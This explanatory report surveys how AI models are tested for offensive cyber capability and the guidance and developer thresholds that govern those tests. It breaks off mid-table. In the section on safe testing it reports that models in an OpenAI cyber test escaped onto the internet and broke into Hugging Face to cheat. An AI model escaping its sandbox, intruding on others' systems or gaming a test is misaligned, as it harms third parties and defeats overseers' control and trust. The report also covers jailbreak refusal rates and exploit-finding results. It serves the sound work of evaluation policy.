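# Who should set the guidelines for evaluating AI cyber risk, and why none are agreed

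## What is an offensive cyber evaluation, and what would guidelines for it have to settle?

An offensive cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model, with the tools its testers give it, can carry out steps of a cyberattack. AI companies run these tests on new models before release, and government institutes, specialist firms and university groups run their own. The results help companies decide whether to release a model, who gets access to it, and how closely to monitor its use.

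Reference guidelines for this work would be a public document that evaluators accept as the default on what to test, when to act, how to test safely and what to publish. None exists. Even on the narrower matter of when the risk from a model becomes unacceptable, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found no authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts. The bodies with a stake in the matter are these:

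- Developers, the companies that build AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), test their own models and decide on release.
- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US government and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
- UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models and publishes many of its results.
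- The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects classified government networks, so it has long experience of both attack and defence.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- Testing companies such as Irregular build test suites and run them for developers.
- Academics build many of the public benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and study how people use models in attacks.

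### How a cyberattack unfolds

A cyberattack is usually a sequence of quite different tasks. The defence company Lockheed Martin described it as a chain of seven stages, and *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses that chain to organise its tests of AI.

A criminal who wants to extort money from a hospital starts with reconnaissance, finding out who works there and which of its computers can be reached from the internet. The second stage is weaponisation, which means preparing a malicious file or an exploit (code or a procedure that uses a software flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow). Delivery gets it to the hospital, often by e-mail. At the exploitation stage, the flaw or a deceived employee lets the attacker's code run. Installation leaves behind a program that survives a restart,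 and command and control is the channel for sending that program orders. The last stage is what Lockheed Martin calls actions on objectives, which here means copying the patient records and locking the servers. Along the way, the attacker usually has to move from the first machine to more valuable ones without the hospital's security staff noticing.

The flaw may be an old one that the hospital never fixed. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix is available.

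A model can be strong at one of these jobs and poor at another. Help with a stage that used to take an expert months matters more than help with one that was always easy. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and compared them with the tests then in use. They concluded that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and had neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold. The setting matters too. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* separates a skill from the surroundings in which an attacker applies it. For example, reconnaissance from outside a network differs a great deal from reconnaissance by someone already inside.

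### The kinds of test

Question sets take the fewest resources to run. The model answers questions about network protocols, encryption or malware, and a program marks the answers. A model that can explain a break-in may still be unable to carry one out, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that question sets reflect an attacker's competence. They see a use for such tests early in development, for instance to catch changes between versions.

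Capture-the-flag puzzles test practical hacking skill. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a small isolated system, and the model scores by retrieving it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes puzzles taken from school, university and professional competitions, which range from analysing an unfamiliar program to breaking a cipher. Scoring is automatic and the puzzles are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing models, although the leading models now solve most of the older sets. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the Anthropic model succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete a year earlier. But the puzzles always have a solution, and no one is defending the system. The developer of the Beam model tested it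 on fifty of Irregular's puzzles, and says in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a strong score is necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world danger.

Exploit-writing tasks use real software. *PACEbench* (2025) uses publicly catalogued flaws and grades each by how often human experts manage to exploit it. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets a goal against current off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw, so the model may have to find a zero-day. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 such challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. These tasks are much closer to real harm than puzzles are, but they cover only part of an attack, and the test conditions affect what a result means. One of GPT-6 Astra's exploits ran code inside a common web browser, but Irregular had switched off the protective layer that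 normally confines such code. An attacker would have needed a second exploit against an ordinary browser.

A cyber range is an isolated imitation of a real computer network in which attacks can be practised. It tests whether a model can carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI explained in July 2026 that attacks in such ranges begin once the attacker already has access to the network, so they don't test whether a model can break in. Its ranges at that time also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended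 ones.

Results from a harder range have since resolved part of that doubt. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows their capability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Irregular added simulated employees who respond to deception, but still acknowledges in *CyScenarioBench* that no such environment fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a working organisation.

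In all of these tests, the model works alone. Most attackers are people, and for them the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift directly in 40 people, paired by their experience of penetration testing (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses). One member of each pair, chosen at random, got a coding assistant running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical network, and each weakness found earned between 1 and 8 points for severity. The people with the model averaged 65.95 points, and those without it averaged 26.75. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model found a weakness in the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it.

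The uplift was about two and a half times in points and more than four times in the share of participants who got inside. The same model working alone scored 76, above either group's average, but never got inside. Testing the model only by itself would have missed the most worrying result. Studies like this are slow and small, though, and their findings are specific to the people and model tested. Because these participants were already experienced, their results don't show what a beginner could do. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without the model.

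### From a task to a release decision

Understanding any score requires two more terms, harness and elicitation. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In OpenAI's puzzle tests, it lets the model type commands on a Linux computer stocked with common hacking tools. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get the most out of a model, by improving the harness, rewording the instructions or paying for more computing. It makes a large difference to scores. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used on each attempt, so every tenfold increase added roughly the same amount of progress, and it found no levelling-off. OpenAI accordingly describes its own scores as probable lower bounds.

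Suppose a developer has finished training a model and is deciding whether to release it. The developer's testers build a range that imitates a mid-sized company's network, with the payroll database as the target. They give the model a harness and a fixed budget and let it try ten times. It reaches the database in four runs, so it scores 40 per cent.

At the 95 per cent confidence level, four successes in ten are compatible with an underlying success rate from about 12 to 74 per cent. A better harness might also have raised the number of successes to seven.

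The testers then compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer or government has said it will act. Developers publish their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a policy that also sets out what they will do when a model reaches one. (The US government's threshold is classified. Under Executive Order 14409, a model whose cyber ability is above it becomes a "covered frontier model".) Suppose a framework's threshold is a model that "can take over a well-defended company network without human help". Somebody has to judge whether the imitation company counts as well defended and, because the threshold doesn't include a percentage, whether succeeding four times in ten counts as "can".

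If the answer is yes, the framework calls for action, but the developer may still be able to release the model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the higher of its two cyber thresholds. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. On 3 September OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the threshold, and released it the same day with stronger protections against misuse.

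A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, rather than of model ability, that someone has judged unacceptable. The simplest estimate of the harm a model adds in a year is N × (p₁ − p₀) × L, where N is the number of attempted attacks, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and L is the loss from each success. With invented figures of 1,000 attempts, a rise in the success rate from 2 to 5 per cent, and a loss of $1 million per success, the added harm is $30 million. If the developer restricts access so that only 100 of those attempts can use the model, the added harm falls to $3 million, but the model's score on the range does not change.

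Jackson and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that one capability can be a manageable risk in one setting and an intolerable one in another. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno compares this to a ladder. Every attacker starts with some rungs already in place, such as skill, money or access, and the risk depends on whether the model supplies the missing ones. People care about risk, but nobody has good figures for N, p₀, p₁ or L, while a range score takes only a few days to get. This partly explains why most developers' thresholds concern capability.

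### Four matters to settle

Guidelines would have to settle which stages of an attack to measure, which kinds of test to use, what harness and budget to allow, whether safeguards are on, and whether people take part.

Guidelines would have to specify what result triggers action. They would need a baseline, because a score means something very different when compared with a beginner without AI, an expert without AI, or last year's model. They would also have to settle where the burden of proof lies. OpenAI began to prepare when it could not rule the capability out, while a stricter reading would require a demonstration first.

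Guidelines would have to cover how to test safely, because a hacking test can lead to real attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber tests had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. UK AISI also had an incident and paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 human testers with the model attempted actions outside the limits they had agreed to, compared with 2 of the 20 without it.

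Guidelines would also have to cover what to publish and to whom. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had found zero-days in widely used products, told the parties concerned, and left the technical details out of its public account. This is in the spirit of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of telling the maker of flawed software first and publishing after a set time for repair. That custom covers software flaws, but not whether to publish a harness, a score or a record of what the model did.

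The payroll test shows that agreeing on one of these matters leaves the others open. Suppose the developer and a government institute accept the same range, the same harness and the same score of 40 per cent. The developer wants to act only at 50 per cent, because it wants evidence of reliability. The institute points out that an attacker can try again, and that three independent attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success. If the developer gives way, the institute then wants to repeat the test with internet access, which a real attacker would have, and the developer refuses because of what happened in July. Even if they find a safe way to do that, they still have to decide whether to publish the harness, which would let outsiders check the score but would also give them a working tool for attacking company networks.

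## What official guidance exists, and what does it leave out?

Governments have published a good deal about AI and cybersecurity since 2024, but much of it is about securing AI systems against people who want to steal them, trick them or corrupt their training data. Evaluators need to find out what a model could do to somebody else's computers, and a company can secure its model very well without knowing that. People often confuse the two problems, partly because NIST writes about both and the titles sound alike.

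Recent name changes add to the confusion. Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the US government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), although some experts think the new term is more aspirational than accurate. Recent US drafts therefore use "SI" for the same technology. CAISI, part of NIST, is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes its job as developing voluntary guidelines and leading unclassified tests of risks such as cyberattack.

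### Guidance on defence

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, also known as IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), has the name most likely to cause confusion. It adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to manage their security, to account for AI. NIST released it for comment on 16 December 2025 as a preliminary draft, which comes before the first full public draft.

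The profile has three parts. "Secure" is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, "Defend" is about using AI to protect the organisation, and "Thwart" is about building resilience against AI attackers, not measuring them. A hospital could use the profile to decide how to prepare for AI-assisted extortion, but the profile gives evaluators no way to score a model. At most, it might help them decide what a "well-defended" test network should contain.

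In May 2026, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the profile to appear that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. Her group was also working with CAISI on "overlays", sets of security controls chosen for particular kinds of AI system, and planned to finish them by 2027. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit the damage. This work is useful for defence, but it doesn't give developers a way to judge whether a new model is too good at breaking into networks.

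### AI 800-1 and the risk of misuse

The closest American document to reference guidelines is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a general-purpose model that could also help someone do serious harm. The guidelines are voluntary. NIST issued the first draft in July 2024, expanded it after comments from more than 70 experts, and released the latest version, the second public draft, in January 2025. That draft was based partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked the same month. As of early December 2026, NIST listed no final version in CAISI's news.

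A developer who follows the draft first writes "threat profiles", before training the model. Each profile names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. For the hospital extortion described earlier, the attacker is a criminal gang and the chain runs from reconnaissance to locking the servers. One skill may need several profiles because, for example, a gang and a government would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

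The developer then estimates the likelihood and impact of each harm, counting only the marginal risk. This is the risk the model adds beyond the tools the gang already has. It corresponds to p₁ − p₀ in the earlier formula for added harm, and using p₁ alone would overstate the danger.

Practice 4.1 contains the most specific advice on capability tests. Evaluators may begin with cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, and should move to more expensive, more precise ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. They should get the highest score they can by adjusting prompts, improving the harness or fine-tuning the model (giving it further training for the task). If a real attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, they should account for the difference when interpreting the score.

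A companion practice on testing safeguards suggests testing the model without them, with them, and inside a finished product. Together, these recommendations answer several questions about what to test, at least in outline. The draft also has an appendix that applies the guidelines to cyber misuse.

Some of this is out of date. In January 2025, a poor score on hacking puzzles was decent evidence that a model could do little damage. Leading models now solve most of the older puzzle sets, so evaluators can't use those puzzles to rule out serious damage from these models and have to run more resource-intensive tests.

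AI 800-1 leaves the release decision to developers. It advises them to weigh risk against "organizational risk tolerances", so each developer decides how much risk is too much. Its firmest instruction to stop concerns theft. A developer that relies on keeping a model confidential should adjust or halt development if the risk of unauthorised access rises, and resume only when that risk is under control.

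Leaving the tolerance open is defensible. The institute points out that misuse depends on attackers' motives and resources and on society's defences, as well as on the model. Evaluators may be unable to match a real attacker's time and expertise, and success at one task may not predict success at another that looks similar. A single national figure would therefore be too strict for some releases and too lax for others. But without any figure, two developers can both follow AI 800-1 and make opposite decisions about the same model.

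The advice on attackers also needs more detail. In the CSIS series, Musheno uses an approach close to the draft's marginal risk and asks CAISI to help develop separate test protocols for different kinds of attacker, comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

### AI 800-2 and the mechanics of testing

NIST's AI 800-2 explains how to run AI benchmarks properly, whatever their subject. NIST announced the initial public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI. They cover choosing a benchmark that suits the test's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledged that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and said it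 expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, based its own advice on the US draft, AI 800-2. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models built by other organisations. It takes three principles of test design from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the cost should be manageable.

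The first two principles can conflict. The Network sensibly advises evaluators always to grade different models' outputs in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It says evaluators who adjust the test to get the best out of a model should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score.

Suppose the developer in the payroll example gets 40 per cent with a basic harness and the government institute gets 70 per cent with a better one. Both could be following this advice. A reader could see from the record that the harness caused the gap, but would still have to decide which score mattered for release.

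The Network's document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift, and "agentic" tests, in which a model uses tools to complete long tasks. That leaves little for offensive cyber evaluation beyond question sets, since hacking puzzles, exploit-writing tasks and cyber ranges usually give the model tools and many steps to complete. The Network does note that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests. For the rest, it refers readers to AI 800-2, academic papers, and a protocol from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, and for uplift studies, to the research organisation RAND. Official advice is most limited for the tests that come closest to a real attack, and governments rely partly on private work for these.

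Two other NIST publications from 2026 deal with evaluation in general. AI 800-3 demonstrates a statistical method that can often estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Better statistics would help with the payroll test, whose ten attempts left a wide margin of uncertainty. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment. The draft assumes that requirements and methods differ a great deal between applications.

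### The Seoul commitments and the EU Code

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further on when to act. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the first 16 companies to sign included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The text is final, but compliance is voluntary. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to check whether its models had crossed them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

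That last promise is stronger than anything in AI 800-1. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments where appropriate. They may base the thresholds on capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The main requirement is that someone can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The commitments set no cyber threshold, and they discuss cybersecurity only in terms of protecting the companies' own models from theft.

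At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The ministers gave as examples AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds.

The European Union has come closest to legally requiring cyber evaluations. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This duty is binding, but nobody has yet agreed on standardised protocols for cyberattack.

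The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in final form in July 2025, adds some detail to the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but signatories can use the Code to show they are meeting their obligations under the Act, which the AI Office enforces.

The Code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that every signatory must assess for these models. It defines the risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model contributes to the risk if it makes such attacks much easier for newcomers or much more damaging, for instance by automatically finding flaws or writing exploits. The Code is the most explicit of these documents in requiring developers to consider offence.

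The Code lists question sets, task-based tests, benchmarks, attempts to defeat safeguards, human uplift studies and simulations as possible methods, and leaves the choice to the developer. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the Code's third appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it claims to), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (somebody else can get the same result). The appendix also calls for testers to try as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would.

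Each signatory must define measurable "tiers" of cyber-offence risk in terms of the model's capabilities, including at least one tier above what the model can currently do. The signatory then explains to the AI Office why a model at a given tier is acceptable.

The Code improves on the Seoul commitments because a regulator sees a signatory's reasoning and can object to it. However, it sets no common cyber tier. A signatory could propose a tier for models that complete the payroll range in 40 per cent of attempts, or in 50 per cent, because both thresholds are measurable.

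### What is still missing

The table compares the documents on the four issues that guidelines would have to settle. A dash means the issue is outside the document's main scope.

| Document and status | What to test | When to act | How to test safely | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1: second draft, January 2025, voluntary | Tasks drawn from threat profiles | Each developer's own risk tolerance | General advice to avoid harm | Developer's choice; sensitive details may go only to authorities |
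| AI 800-2: first draft, January 2026, voluntary | How to choose and run a benchmark | — | — | How to report benchmark results |
| International Network: best practice, July 2026, voluntary | How to choose and run existing automated tests | — | — | The aim of the test and changes made to it |
| IR 8596: preliminary draft, December 2025, voluntary | — | — | — | — |
| Seoul commitments: final, May 2024, voluntary | Severe risks, with no cyber tests named | Thresholds each developer sets | — | How the developer is keeping its promises, with exceptions |
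| EU Code: final, July 2025, voluntary but tied to binding law | Cyber offence, by methods the developer selects | Tiers each developer defines and justifies | Security for models; incident reports to the AI Office | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: version 1.0, October 2026, voluntary | — | When an agent breaks its limits | Controls on agents, monitoring and shutdown | Information about incidents |

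The last row lists official guidance on safe testing, which was missing for most of 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits during training or testing. The practices are voluntary, and it is too early to know whether evaluators outside the United States will treat them as the default.

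The International Network's advice leaves out how to measure uplift, a gap that NIST may partly fill. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST announced a draft on the subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so evaluators still had no settled method at the start of December.

The "when to act" column contains less guidance than it appears to. AI 800-1, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code all address the question but leave the decision to the developer. They differ in how much the developer must explain and to whom. The incident practices do specify when a company should intervene, but only in response to an agent's misbehaviour during a test. They would not call for intervention if a model took over the payroll network in every attempt while staying inside its test environment.

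The documents set out principles for what developers should publish, but with wide exceptions. The Seoul signatories may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial details. The EU Code lets developers make similar cuts to the summaries they publish. AI 800-1 asks developers to describe each test in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, but lets them withhold sensitive documentation from the public. Independent researchers produced a more detailed checklist for reporting tests, called STREAM.

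The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping test questions or answers private makes it less likely that a model has already seen them in training. If the developer in the payroll example keeps its range secret for that reason, its next test of a model will be more reliable, but outsiders won't be able to check the result.

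## Why do AI developers draw their cyber thresholds in different places?

Official guidance leaves each developer to decide when a model is too good at hacking. Their answers differ largely because they measure different things. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. Meta's describe events that a model could cause, such as the takeover of a company's network. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. Anthropic now relies mainly on written arguments that its models are safe enough, and xAI's 2025 framework had no cyber threshold.

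OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the thresholds the company was still applying in September 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The table's wording for Google DeepMind and Meta dates from January 2026 and appears in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. Jackson and colleagues describe xAI's position. A "hardened" system is one whose owners have added protections beyond the usual ones.

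| Developer | Cyber threshold | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | Strong safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | With no human help, the model writes working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and completes a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
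| Anthropic, before February 2026 | The model can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | No risk level attached to this ability |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Public safety goals and published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold |
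| Meta | Cyber 1: automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software. Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through large-scale scams | The same Seoul promise |
| xAI, 2025 | None | A "basic refusal policy" for cyber misuse |

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outsiders. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's top management, which decides.

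OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework explains that on some tests, a poor result can help rule out an ability, but a good result doesn't prove that the model has it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and its test results show what evidence was enough for that rating. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. Experts then set it to work on a hardened browser, where it built an attack that escaped the browser's protective layer and ran commands on the computer.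 On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Whether this amounts to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. The Critical rating was reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in common use and much else depends on them. But another company could have counted two kinds of product under the same definition and given a High rating.

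The promise to halt development also left room for judgement. When Astra first looked like it might be Critical, OpenAI paused only the work on it that did not yet meet stricter security controls, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. The 2025 framework had said OpenAI expected to revise it before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the revision as still to come, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described it as in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

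OpenAI's commitment to "halt further development" required less than the phrase suggests when taken literally. OpenAI could lift the halt by specifying safeguards, and it decided for itself whether they were adequate.

Anthropic used to make a similar promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry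 should do.

The kind of evidence changed too. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations require "a strong argument" that a model won't make catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment. Requiring an argument conveys this uncertainty more honestly than a precise-looking test score would, but it makes the policy harder for an outsider to check.

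Anthropic still covers cyber ability in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Jackson and colleagues note that this framework sorts cyber risks into tiers and takes account of how novel, persistent and automated an attack is.

Meta links each outcome to a scenario and then to an ability it can test. The scenario for Cyber 1 is the complete takeover of a fully patched network, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge for such a service. Meta looks for reliable success at complex capture-the-flag puzzles, at the level of a professional. This link is weak because those puzzles bear little resemblance to a defended network. The scenario for Cyber 2 involves flaws that a team of experts would need a month or more to find, which gives testers a definite benchmark for the model.

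Google DeepMind's wording is the hardest to test. The Forum classifies it as a capability threshold, but it is closer to a risk threshold without a number because it refers to "expected harm".

### Where the thresholds really differ

Cyber thresholds differ partly because each company has a different size of disaster in mind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its legal framework sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A wave of extortion that cost hospitals $5 billion would be well above the lower bar but far below the higher one. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Few cyberattacks would come near that, which may help explain why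 its policy gives them less prominence than biological weapons.

The companies also worry about different attackers. Amazon's threshold concerns someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-funded experts. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, set its threshold at the point where its model cuts an expert's costs of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure by at least a factor of ten. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't specify an attacker for its cyber thresholds, although the second of three tiers in the company's legal framework refers to uplift for "small organizations".

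Whether a threshold concerns beginners or experts affects which test is relevant. Help for beginners mainly increases the number of people who can attack, while help for experts may make the worst attacks worse. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, experienced testers did much better with a model. This is useful evidence about people with some training, but a company whose threshold concerned complete beginners would need a different experiment.

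Developers also differ on whether finding flaws is enough to meet a threshold. Amazon's threshold requires a model to help someone discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta treats taking over a network and discovering zero-days as separate outcomes, and at OpenAI either can be enough for a High rating. OpenAI's approach makes more sense than requiring new flaws in every case, because criminals can do enormous damage with stolen passwords and old flaws that nobody has fixed. A model that only finds zero-days is also dangerous, because a human attacker can exploit them.

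The companies also differ on when to count safeguards. OpenAI rates a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so better safeguards cannot lower the rating. It then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. A model could therefore be rated Critical and still be on sale. In its legal framework, OpenAI bases the final decision on "residual risk", the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's safety arguments likewise concern what users could do with the protected product.

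Residual risk is closer to what the public cares about, but it is hard to measure. In OpenAI's tests, which tried to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could try ten different tricks on Astra, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI has other layers of protection, including programs that watch for misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts, but nobody can calculate it from the refusal score.

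Thresholds are also harder to set because the same skill that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for a defender who needs to fix it. Anthropic is supposed to explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and Meta counts zero-days under Cyber 2 only if the model can exploit them before defenders find and patch them. But none of the thresholds compared here includes a rule for how much defensive benefit offsets a given amount of harm.

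OpenAI dealt with the problem by controlling access. It kept Astra's Critical rating and planned to open the restricted cyber abilities to more defenders, beyond the first testers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. That is a real drawback, but deducting defensive benefits from the rating would have been worse, because a model that finds a flaw in an afternoon gives little protection to a hospital that takes three months to install the fix.

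The last major difference is what a company compares its model with. Amazon counts only the help its model gives beyond other public research and tools. Meta uses black-market prices as its comparison. When OpenAI decides which kinds of risk to track, it asks whether the harm was already possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021.

If the baseline moves with the market, two companies could release equally dangerous models a month apart and only the first would cross the threshold, because the second adds little to what is already available. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to its safeguards. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the competitor. An older, fixed baseline avoids this inconsistency but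 gradually stops reflecting what attackers can get.

### One model under each framework

A hypothetical model takes over a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, starting from outside with no passwords. The network's software is up to date and employees log in with two-factor authentication, but the model deceives one of them and then exploits misconfigured permissions. Experts also spend a month directing the model at current browsers and operating systems, and it finds no zero-days.

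| Framework | Where the model falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
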